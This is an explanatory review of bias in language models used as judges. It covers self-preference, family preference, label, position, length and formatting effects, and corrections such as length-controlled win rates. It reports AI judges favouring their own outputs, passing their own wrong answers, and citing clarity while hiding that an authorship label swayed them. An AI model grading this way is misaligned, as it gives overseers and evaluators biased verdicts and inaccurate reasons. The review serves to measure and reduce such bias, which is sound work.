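Later results are mixed. When Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the CNN/DailyMail summaries, GPT-4 showed no harmful self-preference, even though it had the best self-recognition of the three models.

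Pombal and colleagues found a closer link between self-recognition and self-preference in newer models. They asked nine open-weight judges whether each output was their own, then calculated the self-preference ratio separately for outputs the judges claimed and outputs they did not. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for code the judges correctly claimed and 0.72 for their own code that they did not claim. The judges passed failures in claimed code nearly twice as readily as failures in unrelated models' code, and failures in their own unclaimed code less readily than either. The gap was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 against 0.78) and very small on IFEval (1.16 against 1.09).

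This is still only a correlation. A judge might use whether a program looks correct to decide both whether it wrote the program and whether to pass it. Recognition would then seem to cause the verdict even though it had no effect on it.

Recognition is also a weak explanation for why judges favour some other models. In the preference leakage experiments, judges favoured models trained on text the judges had generated, even though they could not reliably identify those models' answers. A judge may respond to signs of its own influence that it can't report when asked, but likelihood is a simpler explanation.

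### Does the judge reward text it finds likely?

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Perplexity summarises how well a model predicts a whole text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A text has low perplexity for a model when the model gives its tokens high probabilities. If each token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if each has a probability of one quarter, it is 4. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity for it because it generated them using those same probabilities.

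The likelihood explanation goes back to Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri's *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025; first version 2024). They tested eight judges on 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations in which people had voted on pairs of answers. GPT-4 had the largest self-preference. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one.

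To look for a cause, the researchers sorted the comparisons by how much the two answers differed in perplexity. Four of the six open models they could test, including two versions of Vicuna, favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, these four chose their own answers about as often as they chose other models'. This is the fourth test in the table above, and its result supports likelihood over recognition as the explanation.

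The evidence is now mostly of historical interest. The four judges date from 2023 and were weak even then. Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so they never tested the explanation on the judge whose bias most needed explaining. They later added newer Llama models and found that perplexity also affected these models' judgments more than it affected people's. But the dataset contained no answers by those models, so they could not check whether authorship made a difference.

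*Who Judges Matters* provides more recent evidence, this time about family preference. It measured the probability that each judge in a four-family panel assigned to the first 400 characters of each answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families, or perplexities of about 2 and 4.

They then added this measure to a regression that already controlled for quality, style and length. Without it, the family coefficient was 0.299, so the odds of a judge supporting an answer were about 1.35 times as high when the answer came from the judge's own family. Adding likelihood reduced the coefficient by 61% to 0.116, or odds about 1.12 times as high. Answers also received more support when the judge assigned them a higher likelihood than their opponents, whichever family had written them.

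### Why a smaller coefficient does not prove a cause

The 61% does not show how much of the family preference is caused by likelihood, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose Cedar passes 80% of answers that end with a short summary and 50% of answers that don't, and nothing else affects its verdicts. Models in Cedar's family usually write these summaries, while other models usually don't.

| Answers by | Share with a summary | Share that Cedar passes |
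|---|---|---|
| Cedar's relatives | 80% | 74% |
| Other models | 20% | 56% |

Cedar appears to favour its relatives by 18 points. Suppose that Cedar also ends its own answers with a summary, so it assigns a high likelihood to answers with summaries and a low likelihood to answers without them. If a researcher compares only answers with equal likelihood, the 18-point gap disappears. Cedar passes 80% of the high-likelihood answers from each group and 50% of the low-likelihood ones. Cedar's preference for summaries caused both the likelihoods and the verdicts, so likelihood seems to explain all of the favouritism even though it didn't influence any verdict.

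A judge could easily favour its own answers because it prefers their style, not because it wrote them. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, point out that a model may regard a certain style as good and reproduce it, much as a person might imitate an admired author. A judge may also find an answer likely because the answer is correct and well put, in which case the answer deserves some of the credit.

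The percentage is also unreliable. Adding a variable to a logistic regression can change another variable's coefficient, even if the new variable has nothing to do with the effect in question. *Who Judges Matters* therefore calls the 61% descriptive. A real test would vary how predictable the answers are to the judge while keeping their quality the same.

Pombal and colleagues tried to hold likelihood constant by sorting all the outputs into four perplexity groups for each of their nine open-weight judges, then calculating the self-preference ratio within each group. If likelihood fully explained self-preference, the ratio should be close to 1 in every group. Only the group with the lowest perplexity gives usable figures, because the judges' own outputs rarely fell into the others.

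| Benchmark | Self-preference ratio among the most likely outputs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |

The researchers conclude that self-preference has more to do with recognition than with perplexity. Their data support this for code, where a clear bias remained among outputs of similar likelihood, but provide little evidence on the other two benchmarks. On IFEval, the nine judges' overall ratios average about 1.1, so likelihood could account for the little self-preference there was. On HealthBench, the same average is about 1.0, so there was hardly any self-preference to explain. The likelihood groups are also wide, so a judge's own outputs may be the likeliest even within the likeliest quarter.

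These results don't contradict the 61%, because the tasks differ. *Who Judges Matters* asked judges which of two open-ended answers was better, and that choice is largely a matter of taste. Whether a program passes a test is a question of fact, and a judge may get it wrong by repeating its own error. A judge's likelihoods are worth recording as a warning sign, but nobody has yet shown that they cause the bias.

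### The same text under different filenames

Names are much easier to study, because an experimenter can change the name without changing the text. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) did this with three current judges: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

For the first study, Popov took four unpublished texts written without a language model: an overview of junior chess in Wales, a teaching assignment, an exam answer and part of a popular book. Each text went to the judges under six filenames. One was "Document", and the others added "from ChatGPT", "from Claude", "from Gemini", "from Sergey" or "from Chen". The judges had to rate the quality of the writing from 0 to 10 and return only the number. Popov repeated each combination 152 times, which gave 10,944 scores.

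On average, the judges hardly favoured their own family's name. Compared with the two rival names, it changed the score by −0.04 points for GPT, −0.10 for Claude and +0.05 for Gemini. The effect of model names in general also varied by judge. Compared with the plain filename, a rival's name raised the scores Claude gave by 0.28 points, lowered Gemini's by 0.18 and barely affected GPT's.

The effects on single texts were much larger than the averages. With Claude as the judge, the Claude filename lowered the book chapter's score by 0.56 points and the chess article's by 0.49 relative to rival names, but raised the exam answer's by 0.75. Claude's average scores for the best and worst of the four texts were only 1.9 points apart, so a filename could close a good part of that gap.

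The first study used only four texts, all written by one person and none by a model. In the second study, Popov had models from the same three families write 90 texts, one from each family for each of 30 briefs, on topics ranging from eigenvalues to a parking appeal. There were now eight filenames, and the judges returned 25,920 scores. This design allows the effects of the text and the name to be measured separately.

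Popov measured the effect of the text using only the scores given under the plain filename. Popov used the scores judges gave to other families' texts to estimate how lenient each judge is and how good each family's writing is, then predicted the score each judge should give its own family's texts and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. Popov measured the effect of the name by comparing the scores judges gave their own family's texts under that family's name with the scores they gave those texts under rival names.

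| Judge | Effect of its own family's text, no author named | Effect of its own family's name on that text | Effect of a model's name instead of a person's, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 | −0.13 |

All figures are points on the ten-point scale, and only Claude's +0.02 is too small to distinguish from zero. The text affected scores far more than the name did. GPT scored its own family's writing a third of a point higher when no author was named, and adding the correct name made almost no further difference. Its own family's name did change Gemini's scores, but the text had more than three times as large an effect. Claude scored its own family's writing lower, as an earlier Claude model did in Yang and colleagues' pairs of equally good answers. Gemini's text effect was positive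 for all 30 briefs, and GPT's was positive for 29.

The column for text doesn't show why a judge favours its own family's writing, because recognition, likelihood and shared taste would all produce the same figures. With only three judges, any particular bias between the other two families, for or against, would also distort the prediction.

As in the first study, much of a name's effect depended on the text it was attached to. For Claude, only about 18% of the variation due to filenames was the same from text to text, compared with about 63% for GPT and Gemini. Subtracting a fixed correction for each name would therefore not remove most of Claude's label effect.

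The results also depend on how the judge receives the text. Popov had to include the filename in the prompt, because the service that passed requests to the models removed it from uploaded files. There, the Claude filename raised Claude's average score for the exam answer from 3.56 to 4.25. When Popov repeated the test in Anthropic's own software, the filename made almost no difference to the score of pasted text (5.57 and 5.58) and lowered the score of an uploaded file from 4.77 to 4.49. This check covered only one text and one judge, but it is a reason not to treat any of these label effects as a fixed property of a model.

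### "Your own" and "another language model"

A label that names a model conveys the model's reputation as well as its identity. If GPT scores a text higher when it is labelled "Claude", the reason may be praise for Claude's writing in GPT's training data. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* avoids this problem by not naming any model.

The study also removes the author's style. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same ten models then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Although the wording was the same for every model, a simple classifier could tell which model had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

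With no labels, several judges seemed to favour their own selections. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 points higher. But other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers controlled for how good each model's selections were and how severely each judge scored. They also excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings for each quality on two neighbouring scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points. The judges differed widely, so some may still have favoured their own selections while others did the opposite.

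Both the recognition and likelihood explanations would predict this lack of self-preference. Somebody else had written the sentences, so their wording could not be especially likely for the model that picked them, and they lacked the style by which a judge might recognise its own writing. The result is therefore not evidence against the likelihood explanation, although the researchers treat it as such on the grounds that a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it.

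To test the effect of labels, the researchers formed 40 pairs of selections for each judge. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model, and the judge had scored the two almost equally. The researchers then presented every selection twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the score by 0.43 points on average, whichever model had made the selection. The true author made a difference of only 0.02 points.

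All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to those labelled as another model's. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered scores for those labelled as another model's. Claude and DeepSeek only raised scores for their "own" selections, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for those labelled as another model's. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but less for its "own" selections.

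The effect was weaker in a more realistic test with 90 research proposals, which a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label added 0.20 points to the overall score on a ten-point scale. It also raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12, so the label does not simply make a judge more generous.

### Does the judge know its own name?

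Popov's own-name effects of 0.02 to 0.16 points are smaller than this. One possible reason is that the words "your own" identify the judge as the author, whereas a filename with "Claude" in it matters only if the judge connects that name with itself. Popov's prompt did not state which model each judge was.

Lehr and colleagues found that telling a model which model it is can determine which name it favours. They gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and had them write one of two model names after each. On the public ChatGPT website, GPT-4o made the choice that favoured GPT over Gemini 98% of the time. Through the programming interface, where no hidden instruction identified the model, the figure was 53%, close to chance. Adding a line stating that the model was ChatGPT raised the figure to 94%, while a line stating that it was Gemini lowered it to below 1%.

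The assigned identity also influenced product ratings. GPT-4o rated the safety of medical chatbots on a seven-point scale. It rated a GPT-powered chatbot 0.15 points above a Gemini-powered one when the prompt identified the judge as ChatGPT, but 0.55 points below it when the prompt identified the judge as Gemini. Adding an instruction to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced such effects.

The experiments measured models' opinions of brands rather than their grades for answers, and the models are from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may know their own names without being told. Still, the results suggest that name effects may be larger in products that tell the model who it is than in tests run through an API.

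Requiring a judge to explain its verdicts does not guard against these biases. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of texts written by people, with false labels attached. Across 100 pairs of short stories, GPT-4o chose the first story 78% of the time when it was labelled as human and the second as a language model's, and 62% when the labels were swapped. For Gemini the figures were 83% and 61%. Both judges had to give a reason for every verdict, and they cited qualities such as clarity and fluency but never mentioned the label.

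### What hiding the author's name can remove

Hiding names is easy and removes the label effects entirely, provided that it covers every place where the author can be identified. These places include filenames, metadata, phrases such as "your previous answer" and the text of the answer itself. Leaving the judge's own name out of its instructions is also sensible, because without it the judge has less basis for favouring a brand.

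But most of the favour that researchers have measured appeared when the names were hidden. GPT's extra 0.34 points and Gemini's 0.55 come from texts with no named author. In the medical rankings, the average bias was more than one place with the names hidden and slightly smaller with them shown. Hiding names would not remove Claude's tendency to mark its own family down either.

Anonymous text still carries traces of its author. Popov mentions invisible watermarks, favourite words and sentence rhythm, which are harder to remove than a filename. Rewriting the answers removes some of these traces, and in Li and colleagues' experiments it reduced but did not eliminate preference leakage. If the bias comes from likelihood or taste, however, even perfect anonymity would not reduce it, because a judge can prefer a text without any information about who wrote it.

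## Position, length and style: when a general bias helps one model

A judge can distort a ranking without favouring its own answers or those of models in its family. It may reward an answer for its place in the prompt (position bias), its length (length bias), or its formatting and tone (style bias), regardless of what the answer says. These biases apply in the same way to every model's answers, so they help one model over another only if the models' answers differ in the feature that the judge rewards.

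The people who run a test choose the order of the answers, so they can remove any advantage from position, but length and style depend on the model being judged. If Cedar usually writes long answers with headings and Alder writes short plain ones, a judge biased towards length or headings will repeatedly favour Cedar, whichever model family the judge belongs to.

### Position bias needs an uneven order

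Position bias does not arise when a judge scores one answer at a time. In a pairwise comparison, a bias towards the first answer favours Cedar if Cedar's answers come first more often than its rivals' do. If the order is random, every candidate comes first about equally often, and the advantage averages out over many questions.

Position bias can be very strong. The four judges in *Who Judges Matters* chose the first answer 77.8% of the time. In 55.4% of pairs, the judge named a different winner when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. This happened in 78.8% of pairs for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen.

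Simple inconsistency cannot produce a rate above 50%. Suppose a judge prefers one of two answers and picks it with probability p each time, regardless of the order. Its two verdicts conflict if it picks the preferred answer first and the other one second, or the reverse:

reversal rate from noise = 2p(1 − p)

If p is 0.9, the rate is 18%. The rate reaches its maximum of 50% when p is 0.5. Mixing easy and hard questions cannot raise it above 50%, because an average of rates that are all at or below 50% is also at or below 50%.

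A judge that follows position behaves differently. It tends to pick the same place twice, and after a swap the same place holds a different answer. If it picks the first place with probability q, whatever the answers say, then:

reversal rate from position = q² + (1 − q)²

A judge that always picks the first answer reverses every verdict when the order of the answers is swapped. *Who Judges Matters* calculates that Gemma's reversal rate of 78.8% corresponds to a q of about 0.88, and Yi's to about 0.63. The rates for Llama and Qwen are below 50%, so noise, a milder position bias or both could explain them.

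### How judging both orders creates ties

In an invented example, Alder's answer is better than Birch's on 75 of 100 questions and worse on 25. The judge picks the better answer in both orders on 40 of the 100 questions, 30 where Alder's is better and 10 where Birch's is. On the other 60, it picks whichever answer comes first.

| How the test presents the answers | Alder wins | Birch wins | Ties | Alder's win rate |
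|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder always first | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| Birch always first | 30 | 70 | 0 | 30% |
| Random order | about 60 | about 40 | 0 | about 60% |
| Both orders, conflicts count as ties | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60% |
| A judge without position bias | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75% |

Judging both orders removes the advantage of coming first, but it understates Alder's lead. Alder's answer was better on 45 of the 60 questions counted as ties, and Birch's on only 15, so Alder's win rate comes out at 60% when it should be 75%. Judging each pair once, in a random order, gives about the same win rate with half as many calls to the judge, but adds some random variation.

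Position bias reduces measured favouritism in the same way that it reduces deserved credit. The average family lift of 6.7 points in *Who Judges Matters* includes all the pairs on which position decided the verdict, which add nothing to the lift. Among pairs where the judge chose the same winner in both orders, the lift was 21.1 points. The difference shows that a judge can look fairer than it is because it is inconsistent. The higher figure is not a corrected estimate, though, because Qwen contributes many more consistent pairs than Gemma does.

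Treating conflicting verdicts as ties also discards correct verdicts when one answer is better. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. The rule lowered agreement with the correct label for all five, by between 1.5 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 11 points (GPT-4o). On MT-Bench, where the human verdict can itself be a tie, it raised agreement by 1 to 5 points. The loss on LLMBar is partly due to scoring, since a tie there counts as an error. If a tie counted as half a win for each answer, a judge that was right in only one of the two orders would get half credit.

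### Is position bias fading?

The judges in *Who Judges Matters* are open models from 2024. Soumik gave somewhat newer judges 50 pairs of identical answers and subtracted the share of verdicts for the second answer from the share for the first. The difference was at most 0.04, where 1 would mean always choosing the first answer. But this test is easy, because a judge can recognize that the answers are identical and declare a tie.

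Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, used different answers, in pairs that people had already judged. They put the better answer first, then swapped the order and counted how many correct verdicts became wrong. DeepSeek-R1 lost 8% of its correct verdicts, OpenAI's o4-mini 9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 10%. Noise alone could explain losses of that size, since a judge that is right nine times in ten, whatever the order, would lose about 10% of its correct verdicts on a second try. But Kimi K2 lost 25% and the small Qwen3-8B lost 46%, so using a new judge without testing it is still unsafe.

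People have position bias too. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reported that voters favoured the model on the left in comparisons that appeared partway through an ordinary chat. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, now estimates this advantage and subtracts it. Voters also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation, and Arena corrects for that as well.

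### Judges that reward length and formatting

To measure length bias, Soumik had a model expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding new facts. To measure one kind of style bias, Soumik presented the same content as plain prose and in Markdown, which adds headings, bold type and lists. A fair judge should declare a tie each time. The table shows the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the shorter or plain one.

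| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Three of the judges preferred padded answers. Claude's slight preference for short ones amounts to six verdicts out of 50 and could be chance. Most of the judges showed a stronger preference for Markdown, which readability does not seem to justify. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, whereas four of the five judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time, close to the human rate.

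Length bias can also favor short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used school mathematics problems to test reward models, which score answers while other models are being trained. An older reward model, based on DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was verbose and 50% when it was concise. A newer one from the Allen Institute for AI picked it 56% of the time when it was verbose and 81% when it was concise. With the newer model as the judge, a candidate that explained its steps at length would lose credit.

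Zhou and colleagues tested American and Chinese judge models on the same pairs of answers. A model rewrote each pair so that the worse answer was longer or more attractively formatted, and a second model checked that the better answer was still better. The figures are again the share of correct verdicts that became wrong.

| Judge | Country of developer | Lost to length | Lost to formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
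| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | 11% | 22% |
| o4-mini | United States | 31% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 23% | 18% |
| Kimi K2 | China | 13% | 12% |

The four judges show no sign of a national pattern in sensitivity to length, though four are too few to compare countries. The two least sensitive are Claude, an American model, and Kimi, a Chinese one, and the two American judges differ more from each other than the two Chinese judges do. If long answers score higher under o4-mini, they do so whether an American or a Chinese model wrote them.

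A length bias can look like self-preference when the judge also writes long answers, but comparing judges on the same answers can fail to reveal the bias. If every judge rewards length equally, a long-winded candidate such as Cedar will get the same score from each judge and rank too high under all of them.

### Length in the medical rankings

In the medical rankings of *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, an answer that was twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average (95% interval 1.20 to 1.43). This is about as large as the judges' average bias towards their own answers, 1.22 places. The estimate compares answers to the same question under the same judge and adjusts for each answer's position and which model wrote it, so better models writing longer answers cannot alone explain the result. In the simulated consultations, doubling the length was associated with a gain of 1.66 places after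 two turns and about 3 places after six.

This is an association between length and score. Nobody lengthened the answers to test the effect, and a model may write more on questions where it has more to offer. The judges also had instructions to score completeness, so some of the extra credit probably reflects those instructions.

Length does not explain self-preference consistently either. On single questions, judges favoured their own answers less when those answers were longer than usual, by 0.54 places for each doubling in length. In the consultations, they favoured their own conversations more when those conversations were longer, by 0.24 to 0.33 places.

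### Taking length out of a win rate

The best-known correction is a regression that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed for the AlpacaEval leaderboard. At the time, GPT-4 Turbo judged each candidate's answers against those of a fixed baseline, which was also GPT-4 Turbo. The regression estimates what the win rate would have been if the candidate's answers had been as long as the baseline's. In simplified notation:

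P(candidate beats baseline) = σ(quality + φ · tanh(length gap ÷ standard deviation) + question)

The quality term is the difference in strength between the candidate and the baseline, and the question term allows for questions on which the baseline does unusually well or badly. The length gap is the length of the candidate's answer minus the length of the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation of this difference. The tanh function limits the effect of large gaps, giving 0.76 for a gap of one standard deviation and 0.96 for two. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The regression estimates it from whether a candidate wins more often on questions where its answer is relatively long.

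The researchers correct the win rate by setting the length gap to zero and recalculating the probability. In the invented example below, φ is 1 and the question term is zero. On a typical question, Cedar's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and Alder's is one standard deviation shorter.

| | Cedar | Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Quality term | −0.40 | +0.20 |
| Length term | +0.76 | −0.76 |
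| Sum | +0.36 | −0.56 |
| Raw win rate, σ(sum) | 59% | 36% |
| Length-controlled win rate, σ(quality term) | 40% | 55% |

Cedar leads by 23 points before the correction and trails by 15 after it.

On the real leaderboard of March 2024, the correction changed the gaps between models less than in this example, but the changes were still large. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers about half as long as the baseline's. Its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it moved up 20 places. A Mistral model fine-tuned by the company Snorkel, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, almost closing the 19-point gap between the two models.

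The correction also made the leaderboard harder to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its normal answers was 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues instructed it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. The correction narrowed the gap, to 41.9% and 51.6%. The leaderboard's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models in common this improvement could be chance (p = 0.07).

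A correction can create new ways to cheat. The researchers cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and left only the very good ones at full length. The regression then attributed the failures to short length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the starting rate.

The regression also requires both long and short answers from each candidate. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check this. If Cedar's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, the data contain no evidence of how Cedar would do at equal length, and the corrected figure is an extrapolation.

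### Longer, or more complete?

The main objection to such corrections is that a long answer may deserve its higher score. For example, a reply about a drug that covers its side effects is longer and better than one that leaves them out. The regression doesn't measure how much useful information the extra words add, so it removes the entire score increase associated with length.

Suppose half of the length term in the Cedar and Alder example reflects real completeness. Cedar's fair win rate is then σ(−0.40 + 0.38), or 50%, and Alder's is σ(0.20 − 0.38), or 45%. Cedar is ahead again, though by much less than in the raw figures. It stays ahead as long as more than about 39% of the length term reflects real completeness; below that, Alder is the better model. We can't determine the actual share from the verdicts and lengths alone.

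*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis that divided a win rate into the part due to an answer's information and the part independent of its length. It concluded that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. Soumik's judges could also recognise completeness. When Soumik cut 25 full answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges preferred the full version at least 88% of the time. But three of them also preferred the padded answers, so they favoured length more than completeness would justify.

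*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that models judging answers about images favoured the more informative answer even when it was wrong about the picture. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance, because the judges had been relying on a preference that was usually right in the original data.

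Publishing win rates both with and without a correction for length shows whether the correction changes the ranking. If it does, people have to read a sample of the long answers and decide whether the extra material is useful.

### How leaderboards control for style

In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang extended the idea to formatting in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. Their ranking model has a term for the difference in length and one each for the number of headings, bold passages and lists. They divide the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520.

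Length had by far the largest effect of the four. With the controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. People cast these votes, so the preference for long and formatted answers is not unique to model judges. The researchers acknowledge the objection about completeness and suggest randomised trials to address it.

Style control has since become routine. *Arena-Rank*, the published code behind LMArena's leaderboard, includes the extension for style. LMArena also introduced a control for sentiment after noticing that newer models wrote more emotionally. The data company Scale adjusts its leaderboard of human votes for length, Markdown and loading time, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

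The corrections do not transfer automatically from one task to another. In August 2025, LMArena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) that style affected votes on web search differently from votes on ordinary chat. It therefore made the uncorrected ranking the default on the search leaderboard again while it studied the difference.

These methods would suit a test between two states, because a program can count words, headings and lists without anyone reading the answers. The sealed program could apply the correction and release only the adjusted averages. Both sides would have to agree on the size of the correction in advance, and neither could check whether an unusually long answer deserved its score.

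### Short answers with a reference answer

Length and style bias have little effect when a question asks for a number, a name or a single sentence and a program rejects anything longer, because the answers then differ little in length or formatting. Scoring each answer separately removes position bias. Giving the judge a reference answer lets it check the content, so it is less likely to rely on appearance.

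Superficial features can mislead judges even when a question has a definite answer, if candidates can write freely. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, used a model to add superficially attractive features to the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct labels. The error rates of seven small judges, which saw only the question and two answers, then rose by an average of 6.9 points. The increase was largest in mathematics, at 11.1 points, although the judges had originally made the fewest errors there. Limiting answers to the final result would leave little room for such features.

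A reference answer can introduce a style bias of its own. One bias that Lai and colleagues found with their method is a preference for answers that match the source or reference text exactly, even when other answers are just as good. Suppose the reference for the Moon question reads "It turns once per orbit", and a candidate writes "Its day is as long as its month". Both are correct, but a judge with this bias might pass only an answer that uses the reference's wording. If one side's model wrote the reference answers, models that share its phrasing could gain an advantage. A reference that lists the required facts and several acceptable wordings leaves less room for this bias.

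## What reduces the bias: reference answers, reasoning, juries and correction

Hiding names removes label effects, swapping the order of answers deals with position bias, and a regression can adjust for length. None of these stops a judge from preferring its own text for other reasons. The remaining safeguards are meant to make the judge more accurate or to dilute its self-preference with other judges' verdicts. If neither is enough, evaluators have to measure the self-preference and subtract it.

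### Reference answers

A judge may pass its own wrong answer because it makes the same error when grading. A reference answer should help, because the judge can compare the two texts instead of relying on its own knowledge. In Zheng and colleagues' small mathematics test, GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong answers when given a reference answer. But that test counted errors of every kind and did not show whether GPT-4 was more lenient towards its own answers.

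Pombal et al., Roytburg et al., Chen et al. and Yang et al. measured self-preference without showing the judge a reference answer, so their results don't establish how much self-preference would remain if the judge had one.

The closest evidence comes from Pombal and colleagues' tests with checkable criteria. The judge is given the standard, such as the output a correct program should give for a certain input, but must still decide whether the answer meets it. A clear standard gives little protection when it is hard to apply. Self-preference was small on IFEval, where most instructions are easy to check, and much larger on code, where the judge has to trace what a program would do.

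By analogy with coding tests, a reference answer should help most when it is easy to compare with the response, such as when the answer is a single number. It should help less with an essay, because two good essays can differ in almost every sentence. The analogy is imperfect because a coding test doesn't show the judge a correct program, and seeing one might help the judge find its own mistake.

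A direct test would show a judge its own wrong answers and other models' wrong answers to the same questions, with and without the reference answer. Suppose that without the reference, Cedar marks 60% of its own wrong answers and 40% of the other models' as correct. If those rates fall to 12% and 10% with the reference, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 2. If they fall to 30% and 10%, Cedar has become more accurate, but the gap is still 20 points.

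### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict can check a solution step by step, and may find the mistake in its own answer. Chen and colleagues tested this with five Llama and Qwen judges on their three benchmarks with checkable answers. The judges gave a verdict either immediately or after a short chain of reasoning, which averaged between about 100 and 520 tokens. In a third setting, reasoning models based on the same five judges wrote about 400 to 1,500 tokens first. Harmful propensity, the share of cases in which a judge picks its own answer although only the opponent's is right, fell from each setting to the next for every judge on every benchmark.

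Roytburg and colleagues then tested short reasoning with the same five judges and calculated each judge's surplus, which is its votes for its own wrong answers minus its votes for other models' wrong answers. The table shows simple averages over the judges.

| Task | Harmful propensity: no reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning | Surplus: no reasoning | Surplus: short reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
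| Mathematics (MATH500) | 50% | 29% | 22% | +2.1 points | +8.5 points |
| Factual knowledge (MMLU) | 66% | 54% | 49% | +12.8 points | +2.7 points |
| Code (MBPP+) | 52% | 32% | 11% | +4.8 points | +2.1 points |

The fall in harmful propensity is large, but it could come entirely from better judging. If reasoning cuts a judge's votes for its own wrong answers from 50% to 30%, and its votes for other models' wrong answers from 48% to 28%, the judge is much more accurate but still favors its own wrong answers by 2 points. The long-reasoning column is also confounded, because both the judge and the answers changed. The reasoning models had learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1, and each judged its own answers instead of the original model's.

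With reasoning, the surplus fell on factual knowledge and code but rose on mathematics. The rise is uncertain because the three Qwen judges' surpluses in the runs without reasoning are based on only 24 to 29 wrong answers each. On MMLU, the surplus fell for all five judges, for example from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama 3.3 70B. Roytburg and colleagues call the effect of reasoning inconsistent and describe the MMLU results as a rise in self-preference, which is true of the uncorrected votes for four of the five judges. These comparisons are rough because the runs with and without reasoning used different numbers of wrong answers.

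Pombal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two newer judges on IFEval and found no reduction in self-preference. GPT-5's self-preference ratio was 1.71 at low effort, 1.48 at medium and 1.60 at high, but the intervals are too wide to distinguish these values. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 84% of criteria correctly at its default setting and 92% at low effort, but its ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.56, again with overlapping intervals.

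A ratio can rise even when the judge makes fewer mistakes about its own answers. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 20% of failed answers, whoever wrote them, and reasoning reduces this to 8% for its own answers and 5% for other models'. The ratio between the two rates rises from 1.0 to 1.6. Something similar may have happened with Claude.

When Yang and colleagues asked judges to explain their reasoning before choosing between equally good answers, the bias sometimes rose slightly. Reasoning may not help much in such cases because neither answer necessarily contains a mistake. It makes judges more accurate, so it is worth using where answers can be wrong, but it does not reliably reduce the bias.

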